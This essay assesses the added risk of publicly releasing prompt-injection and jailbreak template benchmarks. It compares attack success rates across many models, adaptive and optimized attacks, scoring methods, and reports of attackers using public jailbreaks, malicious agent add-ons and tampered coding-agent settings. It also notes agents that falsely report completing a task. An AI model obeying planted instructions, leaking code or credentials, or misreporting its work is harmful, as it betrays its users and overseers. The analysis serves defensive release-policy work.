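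Other attacks did succeed on the same models. Saban ran 50 episodes from VPI-Bench, a public benchmark, and in six of them Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 took at least a step towards the attacker's goal. Five of the six were among the 20 episodes that involved email or chat pages. Login screens stopped most of these attempts from going further. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a whole computer, between 12.0% and 14.4% of single attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party digest of the company's figures. Liao and colleagues recorded a rate of 50% for the related Claude Opus 4.6 in tests that combined web pages with a desktop.

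None of this contradicts Saban's zero, because the attacks and settings were different. But it shows that the zero applies only to a particular set of templates on a few mock websites, and gives little idea of how the same models would respond if someone reworked the templates for another setting.

### What the release might add

The measured rates can go into the formula for added harm, but the number of attempts and their targets have to be invented. Suppose that attackers make 10,000 attempts in a year with texts like these, and that the attempts never succeed on frontier models but succeed 6.5% of the time on older systems, roughly the combined rate for Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Then 65 attempts succeed if attackers aim 10% of them at older systems, and 585 succeed if they aim 90% there.

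If 80% of the attempts would have happened anyway, using other texts that work equally well, the release adds 13 successes in the first case and 117 in the second. The table also covers the case where the rate on frontier models is at Saban's upper bound.

| | 10% of attempts on older systems | 90% of attempts on older systems |
|---|---|---|
| Successes if the frontier rate is zero | 65 | 585 |
| Added by the release | 13 | 117 |
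| Successes if the frontier rate is 2.60% | 299 | 611 |
| Added by the release | 60 | 122 |

The uncertainty about the success rate on frontier models would justify the expense of a larger test if most attempts go to those models, but it hardly matters if most go to older systems. With the frontier rate at zero, moving attempts from frontier models to older ones multiplies the added successes by nine.

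The 6.5% rate could be too low or too high. It is an average over 46 templates, most of which hardly ever worked. An attacker who reads the published results and uses only denial-of-service templates might succeed 36.7% of the time, and the release would then add about 73 or 661 successes instead of 13 or 117. But both rates come from short reading tasks. If most older agents in use do longer work, Sonnet 4's record of 0 in 95 is the better guide and the true number could be close to zero. Saban tested no open-weight agents, some of which may be weaker than either older model.

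Each successful attack probably causes only a small loss, since most successes in this test just stopped the agent's task. The agent gives no answer, the user notices and asks again, and no money or private data is stolen. If each stop wastes two dollars' worth of the user's time, 117 stops cost $234 in total. Few criminals would bother, since they gain nothing, though a vandal or a business rival might.

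Stopping an agent can do more damage if nobody is watching. An agent that falsely reports paying a bill may leave its user with a penalty, and one that stops checking security alerts may let a different attack go unnoticed. Saban's older models stopped while reading information from web pages, so the tests do not show whether they would stop as readily while paying bills or checking alerts.

The 56 templates did only mild harm in tests, which is a better argument for releasing them than their zero success rate on frontier models. Even on the older models, they mostly just interrupted short tasks, and the ones meant to steal data or passwords achieved little or nothing. The argument would be stronger if Saban had tried the data and password templates on a weak open-weight agent and they had failed there too.

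### SkillBench

The same release contains a second benchmark, SkillBench, to which neither argument applies. It tests coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, and its attacks are designed to steal code and credentials. Saban published 54 hand-written attack methods, and five simpler ones for comparison, in the same archive and under the same licences as CUA-Handcrafted.

| Model | Best method | All reported methods |
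|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 120 (33.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 of 100 (79%) | 227 of 340 (66.8%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96 of 100 (96%) | 264 of 300 (88.0%) |

All 40 successes against Sonnet 4.6 came from one of the three methods reported, and the other two failed in all 80 of their attempts. The table covers only a few of the 54 methods. Saban calls them a representative subset but doesn't explain how they were chosen, so the success rates for the whole collection could be much lower.

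The scoring seems adequate for rates this high. A language model judged whether the agent had carried out the specified harm, not just taken a suspicious step towards it. Saban relabelled a sample of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with at least 90% of them. Errors at that rate could not make a harmless method appear to succeed in 40 out of 40 attempts.

Saban thinks developers have trained their models heavily against attacks on web pages, which many researchers study, and much less against attacks on coding agents. That is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the two benchmarks use different attacks, tasks and scoring. The more successful SkillBench methods may be stronger attacks. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 also show the opposite pattern. The attack that succeeded on a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment,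 VentureBeat reported.

A release decision should depend on the success rates, whatever their cause, and they are high on the models whose resistance is supposed to make the release safe. Saban's three ethics answers cover only the browser templates, not SkillBench, and include no mention of warning Anthropic or OpenAI before SkillBench was published.

SkillBench might still lead to few real attacks. The hostile material has no effect until a developer loads it, and Saban does not claim that anyone is distributing such material. A coding agent that asks for approval or has no access to the outside network may also be hard to exploit. To call the added risk small, an author would need evidence on both the number of attempts and the defences around the model.

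Even a small share of the attempts could add more harm than all those in the earlier example. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 attempts use SkillBench's best method for GPT-5.4 on coding agents that run that model with no further protection. At the measured rate, 79 would succeed. If 80% of those attempts would again have happened anyway with an equally effective method, the release adds about 16 thefts of code or credentials. By comparison, a thousand attempts on older systems with the browser templates added only 13 successes, most of them interrupted tasks.

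## Experiments on whether a low success rate lasts and what a success is worth

Saban's success rate of zero comes from one set of hand-written texts, tried on two models in April 2026. An author who cites such a result to justify a release assumes that it will also hold for other models and for attackers who rewrite whatever fails. Controlled tests provide evidence on both assumptions and give some idea of how much an attacker gains from a successful attempt.

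### Newer models usually resist better

In February 2026 Anthropic published tests of its models as browser agents. An attacker got ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios to plant an instruction that the agent would obey. With extended reasoning off and no protection outside the model, at least one attempt worked in 192 scenarios (49.36%) on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in five (1.29%) on its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

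If one counts attempts instead of scenarios, the success rate in the same results was 16.23% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.29% on Sonnet 4.6. An earlier browser test by Anthropic found that 13.8% of the attacks Sonnet 4.5 encountered succeeded. Published figures for Sonnet 4.5 in the same kind of work therefore range from 13.8% to 49.36%, which a careless reader could mistake for a difference between two models.

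Safeguards that work outside the model can also make an older model more resistant to attack. With Anthropic's updated safeguards, attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2.06% of scenarios, not far above the rate for Sonnet 4.6 without them. But in the earlier test, an old version of the safeguards cut the rate on Sonnet 4.5 only from 13.8% to 10.8%, while an improved version cut it to 1.9%. A firm that still runs Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be fairly safe or badly exposed, depending on its safeguards.

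Sonnet 4.6's resistance to attacks improved much less when it was operating a whole computer. An attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 92.9% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and in 64.3% against Sonnet 4.6.

Attacks succeeded more often against some newer models than against their predecessors. In RedTeamCUA, the benchmark that combines web pages with a desktop, attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 60% of the time against the later Sonnet 4.5, according to Saban. Part of the rise may come from the newer model's greater skill at carrying out the attacker's goal rather than from weaker resistance, though the victim is worse off in either case.

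OpenAI's newer model also scored lower against attacks that the company already knew about. VentureBeat reported that the robustness score for connectors, which link a model to outside services, fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

A jailbreak's success rate can also rise from one model to the next. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) asked several models 50 harmful biology questions. Their simplest jailbreak got correct answers 27.3% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67.3% of the time from its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

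Differences between companies can also be larger than differences between generations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model in July, includes a comparison based on 1,130 planted instructions. The security firm Gray Swan had collected them in a contest, and the testers kept those that transferred well between models.

| Model | Chance of a success within 15 attempts |
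|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and its models did better than its rivals' models, which is a reason for some caution. But it built the benchmark with Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other developers, and it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the rivals' models ran on public services that may have had some. GPT-5.6 Sol was a frontier model in July 2026, but an attacker with 15 ready-made texts had a one-in-five chance of success against it. The claim that the newest models resist attacks is therefore too broad, even for attacks that nobody adapts to the target.

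### Model size in the MLCommons tests

Maple and colleagues found that their eight open-weight models gave, on average, 7.57 percentage points more unsafe answers under attack than for plain requests. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three models they classed as small (no more than 31 billion parameters). If each model counts equally, the gap for the five larger ones must have averaged about zero.

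This is thin evidence for an effect of size. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the three small models, helped generate one of the attacks, and Maple and colleagues also used it to choose the most effective settings for all of them. They acknowledge that this may have inflated its gap. They counted Gemma 4 31B as large, although its name puts it right at the boundary, and its gap was negative. If they had counted it as small, the small models' average gap would have been about 16 points or less.

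Model size is also hard to separate from model age. Each group includes one Google model, but the small one is from the Gemma 3 generation and the large one is from the newer Gemma 4.

It is also unclear why the larger models did better. The three that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack may have recognized the attacks, failed to follow them, or given disguised answers that the automated judge could not read. Maple and colleagues describe a threshold, found by other researchers, below which a model cannot decode a disguised request and so responds harmlessly. Above it, a model understands the request and complies unless its safety training covers that disguise. By that logic, greater capability can make a model easier to attack. Failure to understand seems a less likely explanation for the largest models here than for the smallest, but the tests do not rule it out.

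Maple and colleagues also attacked the large models with the settings that had worked best on three other models, including the small Qwen. They note that attacks optimized for one model do not always transfer to others. An attacker who tuned the attacks to the large models directly might find a wider gap.

The average gap was 19.8 points in a previous version of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues have since changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the judge, so the fall to 7.57 does not show progress. Among the small models, the gap was about as wide as before.

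### The same model against better attackers

Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 in the browser succeeded more often in the next test. By May 2026 Anthropic was using 129 new environments and attacks by professional red-teamers, again with ten attempts in each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned at length and had no outside safeguards. The figures for Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the later test come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from Anthropic's own reports.

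| Model | February 2026 test | May–July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.24% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 5.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 3.70% |

For Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from about one attempt in 400 to one in two. This 200-fold rise does not measure the effect of better attackers alone, because the websites were also different and Anthropic chose environments with strong attacks that the agent was certain to see, which raises the rate by design. Still, the February figure was a poor guide to what a skilled person could do to the same model three months later. The February test did not use fixed texts, since its attacker could adapt too.

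The later column also gives little support to the idea that newer or more capable models are safer. Mythos 5 was five times as easy to attack as the earlier Mythos Preview and about thirty times as easy as Sonnet 5.

Something similar happened with coding agents. In February, Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in every scenario, and Anthropic said it was investing in stronger adversaries. In July, the attacker succeeded at least once against the newer Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios. A better attacker is the simpler explanation, because Anthropic had by then trained its attacker on an earlier set of models, but Opus 5 may be weaker than Opus 4.6 against such attacks.

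### Optimized attacks and repeated attempts

Published success rates for optimized attacks are often far above the 0% that Saban found for hand-written ones. For example, the optimized attack RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Saban thinks the difference is due to wording, because hand-written texts resemble what developers train their models to reject, while automated searches find texts that do not.

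That explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the optimized attacks ran on older models in other test environments. Saban's own small search does not test it either, because Saban would have taken any result as support. A success would have counted as a direct measurement of the advantage of optimized wording, and Saban counts the failure as even stronger evidence of that advantage.

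Comparisons on a single model are more useful. The clearest is the *BrowseSafe++* experiment, where planted instructions almost never worked on GPT-5.5 at first but succeeded in most tasks after repeated revision. Brown and colleagues made another such comparison, allowing up to twelve calls to the target model per question. On GPT-5, their simplest jailbreak produced 1.3% correct answers, no better than asking directly, while two attacks in which a second model revised the text reached 13.3% and 18.7%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the simplest jailbreak reached 67.3%, and the two automated attacks did slightly worse. In these tests, optimization helped most where the simple attack failed, so a zero success rate for simple texts is a poor predictor of how well optimized texts would do.

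Attackers who can keep trying do not even have to revise their attacks. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The first ten attempts were therefore almost as useful to the attacker as independent ones, but the next ninety were much less useful, presumably because attacks on some targets almost never succeeded.

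Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in plain words, without an attack template, to Llama 2-7B, an old open-weight model. The model complied with none of them when asked once, but when they sent each request 100 times, an automated judge counted at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since it had so many responses to judge, and some responses were incoherent.

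Tests with adaptive attackers can overstate how often attacks succeed. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, but it also calls its own tests "deliberately permissive". Its attackers practise on the same scenarios they are scored on and are allowed 200 attempts. Someone attacking a company's private agent can rarely do either, so their success rate is probably well below the rate measured in adaptive tests.

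Some success rates also stay low against stronger attacks. An attacker that Anthropic had optimized directly on 14 computer-use scenarios broke Opus 5 in only one of them, compared with seven for Opus 4.8. When Anthropic turned on its strongest browser safeguards, which check the model's inputs and the agent's planned actions, success on Mythos 5 fell from 29.7% of attempts to zero. That result would be weaker evidence if the red-teamers had never adapted their texts to the safeguards, but it is much stronger evidence than the same result with unchanged templates.

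None of these experiments compared attackers who started from a public set of templates with equally skilled attackers who started without one, and a release decision needs that comparison. If a good search finds a working text from any starting point, publishing templates gives attackers little extra help. But if most searches fail because they lack a decent first draft, a template with a measured success rate of zero could still be very useful to someone who intends to improve it. *BrowseSafe++* shows that revising instructions that nearly always fail can make them work, but not how much of that work a published template saves.

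### When a success is no use to the attacker

A successful jailbreak may not help the attacker, because a model can comply with a request and still produce nothing of value. The success rate of prompt injection is a closer measure of what the attacker gains, provided that the test counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's final goal, such as getting an agent to send them private files.

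The crudest way to score a jailbreak is to look for phrases of refusal and count every response without them as a success. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, was an attempt to do better. A judge decides whether the model refused and then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The combined score, as Nguyen and colleagues set it out, is:

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

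Here *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, *s* is the specificity rating and *c* is the convincingness rating. A refusal always scores 0. Any other answer scores 1 if both ratings are 5 and 0 if both are 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the score was above 0.5, so an answer with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and does not count.

Nguyen and colleagues applied both scoring methods to eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models. Attacks that used rarely spoken languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in four (2.7%) under the StrongREJECT criteria. These attacks ranked first of the eight by the refusal-phrase test and last by StrongREJECT. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

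Of 1,000 attempts with such an attack, a paper could truthfully report 960 as successes, though perhaps 27 would contain a specific and convincing answer. The added-harm formula should use the 27, or else use the 960 with a very low loss per success.

The average over all eight attacks fell less steeply, from 68.3% to 26.8%. It was 20.0% under a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, but the two stricter judges often disagreed about which attacks worked. For persuasion attacks, the success rate was 52.7% under one and 6.7% under the other. Nguyen and colleagues did not check either judge against human labels, so it is unclear which was more accurate. They also used a different judge model from the one in the original StrongREJECT, so the original's accuracy checks do not apply.

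People find usefulness hard to judge as well. Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers rate 40 responses for whether the model treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave practical help. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reviewers' agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict of safe or unsafe, but only 0.63 on practical help. The benchmark's rule makes the verdict easier, because for most kinds of harm a response is unsafe if it fails on either count. The 18.65% of answers under attack that counted as unsafe therefore include some that approve of a crime but give no practical help. This rule suits a developer who wants its model to do neither, but the resulting figure overstates the help that attackers received. On the other hand, the automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses in a human-labelled set, and some of those may have been useful.

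The odd form of a jailbreak request might also make a model less capable than usual. This clearly happened with the translation attacks on small models, but it need not happen with strong ones. In tests by Brown and colleagues, jailbreaks raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct answers from 64.7% to between 86.0% and 88.7%. Since no model can score above 100%, remaining refusals and lost ability together lowered the score under the most successful attack by at most 11.3 points. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and choosing an option is much easier than writing out a workable plan.

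### When the attacker could have found the answer elsewhere

Even a correct and specific answer adds nothing if the attacker could have got it elsewhere. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open-weight models without effective safeguards were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing misuse tests. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in HarmBench, a widely used set, most of the models they tried, including fairly weak ones, scored above 80% with a simple template.

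This changes what a high success rate on an older model means. If a template works 80% of the time on such a model, on questions that a patient person could answer with a search engine, it saves time but gives almost no new ability. For this kind of misuse, the author has a decent case for release even if frontier models don't resist the template.

To find out when a jailbreak does matter, Brown and colleagues defined misuse uplift as a subtraction:

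uplift = success rate of the attack on a strong model − success rate of a weak, unguarded model asked directly

The researchers then built a test hard enough to show a difference. A model wrote 4,800 candidate questions, and they kept those that three strong and willing models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. This left 50 biology questions.

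On these questions, the weak model did about as well as random guessing, which would score 25% with four options. Most of the attacks on most of the strong models scored well above that, but the best jailbreak on GPT-5 reached only 18.7%. An attacker could still benefit from that jailbreak by taking the model's answer when it gives one and guessing otherwise, but it is much less useful than a success rate alone suggests.

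Decomposition attacks, which split one harmful task into several innocent-looking questions, were the most effective method on GPT-5, reaching 50.6%. They do not rely on a reusable text that disguises a single request. If the attackers who can do the most damage prefer decomposition, a public set of jailbreak templates gives them little they would want.

The argument that a low success rate means a low risk of misuse still partly holds for hard questions. Someone who needs only simple help can use an older model, and probably doesn't need a template. But a difficult task requires a strong model, so a template that fails on all strong models adds little for someone attempting one. This applies only to jailbreaks, because in a prompt injection even an old model can leak a customer database it has access to.

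The value of the reply depends on the weak model it is compared with. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. But they checked the questions with three models that did not refuse them, and two of these, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, come from open-weight families. They counted an answer as correct when all three models agreed, so each model got all 50 questions right by definition. If the baseline had been DeepSeek-V3, none of the attacks on closed models would have shown any uplift. An attacker who can run or rent a model of that size would not have needed to jailbreak GPT-5 for these questions, or to use a template on DeepSeek-V3, which answered them without one.

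## What attackers already have and which older systems remain in use

Brown and colleagues measured an attacker's gain against a weak model they chose. For an author who releases templates, the baseline is whatever attackers already have, and the number of victims depends on which systems people still run.

### The public stock of attacks

The research literature alone describes many attacks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the attacks named in 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026, excluding attacks that require access to a model's training. This produced 6,366 records, many of them duplicates. GCG, a well-known automated search for jailbreaks, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. Merging the duplicates left 2,521 distinct attacks, including 1,350 jailbreaks and 267 prompt injections.

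The survey lists named methods, not attack templates. Each record gives the method's name, category and source paper, which may contain full attack texts or only a description. Saban had to write some of the CUA-Handcrafted templates from such descriptions. The survey therefore shows that attackers have many ideas to use, but it doesn't show how many ready-made texts they can download.

The survey also missed many papers. Iyer and colleagues found that their collection contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers in another survey's reference list. If that share is typical, the full literature contains about 3,000 papers, though 26 is a small sample. The 18 missing papers described only techniques that the collection already covered. The researchers also estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks add a new type and that the rest are variants.

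An author can fairly cite this as evidence that one more set of familiar jailbreaks adds little. The argument is weaker for a set of unusual attacks. None of the six public benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited tests attacks meant to disrupt a service, and the 103 distinct attacks of this kind come from only 49 papers. Denial of service was also the most successful category in Saban's browser tests. Those templates may therefore add more to what is already public than another 56 role-play jailbreaks would, even if an interrupted task usually does the victim little harm.

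The sizes of common test sets can give a false impression of how many templates are public. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) lists several sets by their number of "probes", a word that covers both harmful requests and attack texts. The table separates requests from attack texts and adds InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks of prompt injection against agents.

| Test set | Size | What the number counts |
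|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 510 | Harmful requests (its 18 attack methods are separate) |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | Harmful requests |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Test cases with planted instructions |
| AgentDojo | 629 | Test cases with planted instructions |
| garak, a free scanning tool | about 140 | Attack probes |
| Maiorano's larger set | 60 | Attack templates |
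| CUA-Handcrafted | 56 | Attack templates |

The first three sets contain a total of 1,130 requests, some of which overlap in subject, and a model that refuses harmful requests should refuse all of them. The figures for InjecAgent and AgentDojo count combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, so one attack text can be used in many cases. Adding up the whole column would therefore greatly overstate the number of existing templates.

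Attackers can, however, cheaply produce many variants of a template. Maiorano had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive model, reword each of the 60 templates five times. A simple filter for known phrases blocked four of the 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and five of the 100 reworded ones (5%).

This does not show that the reworded attacks work on a model with safety training. Maiorano also put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the filter and recorded no additional blocking, but the test counted a refusal only if it contained the filter's stock phrase or came with an error code. The test would therefore have missed most refusals that Gemini wrote in its own words.

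Anyone with a public set of attack templates and a cheap model can produce hundreds of variants in an afternoon. If a new release consists of similar templates, its test results may be more useful to an attacker than the templates.

### Attackers who copied public jailbreaks

Google has seen attackers use public jailbreaks as templates. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) examined what government-backed hackers and propaganda campaigns had typed into Gemini. In a handful of cases, attackers had pasted in a public jailbreak and added their own request at the end, such as one for ransomware, but the attempts failed.

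One group tried at least two public jailbreaks on Gemini. With the first, the group obtained a harmless script for converting data, but Gemini refused to provide the same code in another programming language. With the second, the group asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session.

Google illustrated its account with a jailbreak from a public collection on GitHub. Google did not say whether any of the copied texts came from a research benchmark.

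The analysts started with groups they already knew and then read those groups' prompts, so they could have seen successes as well as failures. That makes the result more informative than a count of attempts that a filter caught. But Google was judging its own product, the sample covered only accounts it could link to these groups, and "a handful" is too vague to give a success rate. Google Cloud's later page, *AI risk and resilience*, makes the slightly weaker claim that the groups were "largely unsuccessful" in getting past the safeguards.

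Government-backed groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, mainly for work such as translation, research on published software flaws and fixing code. Most of this misuse required no jailbreak. Gemini helped with much of it because the requests looked ordinary. Even a perfect jailbreak template would have helped these groups only with the tasks that Gemini refused.

### False pretexts and bought access

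Later that year, attackers were turning to false pretexts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025). At least one pretext worked. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes how an attacker used it to get help from Gemini and then reused it. In effect, the attacker had found a private template. This is only one case, but it shows why attackers might value the logs in a release.

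The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who posed as security experts to get help finding software flaws. Google calls this a simple form of jailbreak. The flyingpenguin blog post *Mark of the Prompt* objects that it is routine professional prompting, which Google has relabelled to make its defences look more effective. If the post is right, some of these attackers had no refusal to overcome, so a template would not have helped them.

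Google also wrote that, in early 2026, attackers had not "achieved breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic of frontier models". In a separate post that February, Google (2026) reported no direct attacks by government-backed hackers on frontier models. Both statements are consistent with the tests in which simple templates did badly, but Google has a product to defend. It also did not say what counts as a breakthrough, and a jailbreak that helps one criminal with one task may not qualify.

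The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes underground services that sell criminals unrestricted AI but actually run on jailbroken commercial models. Their customers don't need a template, which limits how much a public release could help them. But people would have little reason to pay if effective free jailbreaks were easy to find, so a good public template could undercut these services and reach people who cannot afford them.

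The reports also bear on Saban's unstated premise that attackers care about the newest models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers registering accounts automatically, exploiting free trials and pooling accounts to get premium access. Google regards the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers who go to this trouble evidently do not think a free older model is good enough for everything they want to do.

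But some tasks don't need a very capable model. PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware in Google's May report, sends a description of the victim's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and uses the answer to operate the phone. Its built-in instructions give the model a harmless-sounding role, meant to get past its safeguards. The developers chose a small model from an earlier generation, perhaps because it was cheap and fast, or because it was current when they wrote the malware.

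So the premise is partly right: attackers seek out the strongest models for difficult hacking, but not for everything.

Anthropic's reports show that frontier models attract serious attackers despite their safeguards. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. In a separate study of people who used AI for hacking, Anthropic rated 33% as medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second.

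That increase reflects what attackers did with AI. It is not a jailbreak success rate, and it can't be used to calculate how many extra attempts public templates caused.

### Attacks on deployed agents

Attackers have simpler ways to attack an agent than using prompt injection templates. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers in early 2026 who targeted the software around AI models instead of the models themselves. Some distributed malicious skills (add-ons) for OpenClaw, an agent with wide access to its user's computer. The skills contained hidden code that could run on that computer. Because such code doesn't depend on the model following planted instructions, the model's resistance to them gives no protection.

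Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes another case, in which suspected North Korean hackers tampered with the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it fetched a backdoor when users started it. The attack again involved the software around the model.

The attacks in SkillBench, the second benchmark in Saban's release, work only if a developer loads hostile material. Attackers who can get a victim to install malicious code may see no reason to use a template as well. But the OpenClaw case shows that criminals already have a way to deliver hostile add-ons to agents, which SkillBench does not give them. A template that hides its purpose in ordinary language might then be useful if a scanner would catch malicious code.

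OpenClaw's public marketplace now automatically scans every add-on for unsafe embedded instructions as well as harmful code. An author would learn more about the added risk by testing how well the scanner detects the SkillBench attacks than by running another test on an unprotected model.

### How long older systems stay exposed

Attackers can use a template against an older model only while some system still runs that model. For a hosted model, the developer decides how long that is. When the developer switches the model off, every application that calls it has to move to another model or stop working. If Anthropic and OpenAI withdraw Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o everywhere, the success rates that Saban measured will no longer apply to models that attackers can reach. An author can therefore use published retirement dates to estimate how long this part of the risk will last, although cloud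 companies that resell a model may keep it available for longer.

A hosted model can also become harder to attack before it is retired. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google, describes how the company drew on misuse it had observed to strengthen its filters and Gemini itself. Anthropic likewise used what it learned from disrupted operations to improve its safeguards. The model that replaces a retired one is usually, though not always, more resistant too, as the tests of successive models showed.

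Downloaded copies of an open-weight model persist even if the developer publishes a better version and removes the old one from its website. Companies may keep the old copy because it works, because they have adapted it to their data, or because nobody is responsible for replacing it. Other people can also continue to share it.

Suppose a template works on 10,000 agents running a hosted model and 500 running an open-weight one (these figures are invented). The developer will switch off the hosted model in six months, while the number of open-weight agents halves each year. Releasing the template then exposes the hosted agents for a total of 5,000 agent-years and the open-weight agents for about 720. The hosted model accounts for most of the exposure, even though copies of the open-weight model are permanent.

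If the author waits six months, exposure through the hosted model falls to zero, but exposure through the open-weight model falls only to about 510 agent-years. Waiting is therefore very effective in this example, but it would achieve much less if most of the vulnerable agents ran downloaded models.

The number of copies matters far less for a jailbreak, because the attacker needs only one copy. The risk from prompt injection depends on how many copies read material from outsiders and what they are allowed to do with it.

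Download counts and internet scans are misleading measures of use. Download counts include researchers' tests and abandoned projects, and leave out copies that a company makes internally. A scan for self-hosted models finds servers that accept requests from anyone. It misses a mail assistant behind a company's firewall, even if that assistant reads mail from anyone and can open the customer database. It would find an open server that only answers questions, but that server might have nothing for a prompt injection to steal.

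An author using the added-harm formula needs the number of working agents by model and permissions. Developers of hosted models can count calls to each version, though they may not know what their customers' agents are allowed to do. For downloaded models, a survey of organizations would be more accurate than a scan if respondents know which models their suppliers use.

### What the history of published exploits can show

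An exploit is a program or procedure that takes advantage of a software flaw. People have argued for decades about whether publishing exploits leads to more attacks. The study mentioned earlier found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because researchers who write exploits and criminals who attack are both drawn to serious flaws.

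In this invented example, attackers exploit half of the serious flaws and 2% of the minor ones, whether or not anyone has published an exploit.

| | Attacked, exploit published | Attacked, no exploit published |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Minor flaws | 2 of 100 (2%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| All flaws | 32 of 160 (20%) | 38 of 940 (4%) |

In the bottom row, attackers exploited flaws with published exploits at five times the rate of other flaws, but comparing flaws of similar severity removes the difference here. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row might attribute the difference to publication. In practice, severity scores do not capture everything that makes a flaw attractive to attackers, such as how many companies use the software.

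If attacks on a flaw jump the day after someone publishes an exploit, publication is a plausible cause. But researchers sometimes publish because attacks have already begun, and a vendor may release its patch on the same day, which attackers can use to find the flaw. According to Hindustan Times, Google has found that AI agents can now compare a program before and after an update, work out what changed, and write and test an exploit. As this gets easier, withholding exploit code delays attackers less, and companies have less time to install patches.

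Attackers use published material. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that they mostly still go after known, unpatched flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a North Korean group send thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. The Google group also saw attackers experiment with a public collection of more than 85,000 real flaws. A Chinese reporting platform gathered these flaws between 2010 and 2016, and someone later packaged them for use with Claude.

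The collection is probably the closest parallel to a released set of attack templates. Security researchers reported the flaws for a legitimate purpose, and up to 16 years later attackers were trying to learn from them with tools that did not exist when the flaws were reported. The parallel is imperfect because the collection served as study material for finding new flaws, and Google did not say that it led to a successful attack. Still, it suggests that authors should not judge a release's useful life only by the models on which it was first tested.

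Exploits and templates remain useful where organizations don't update their systems, and AI may make both easier to rebuild from a description.

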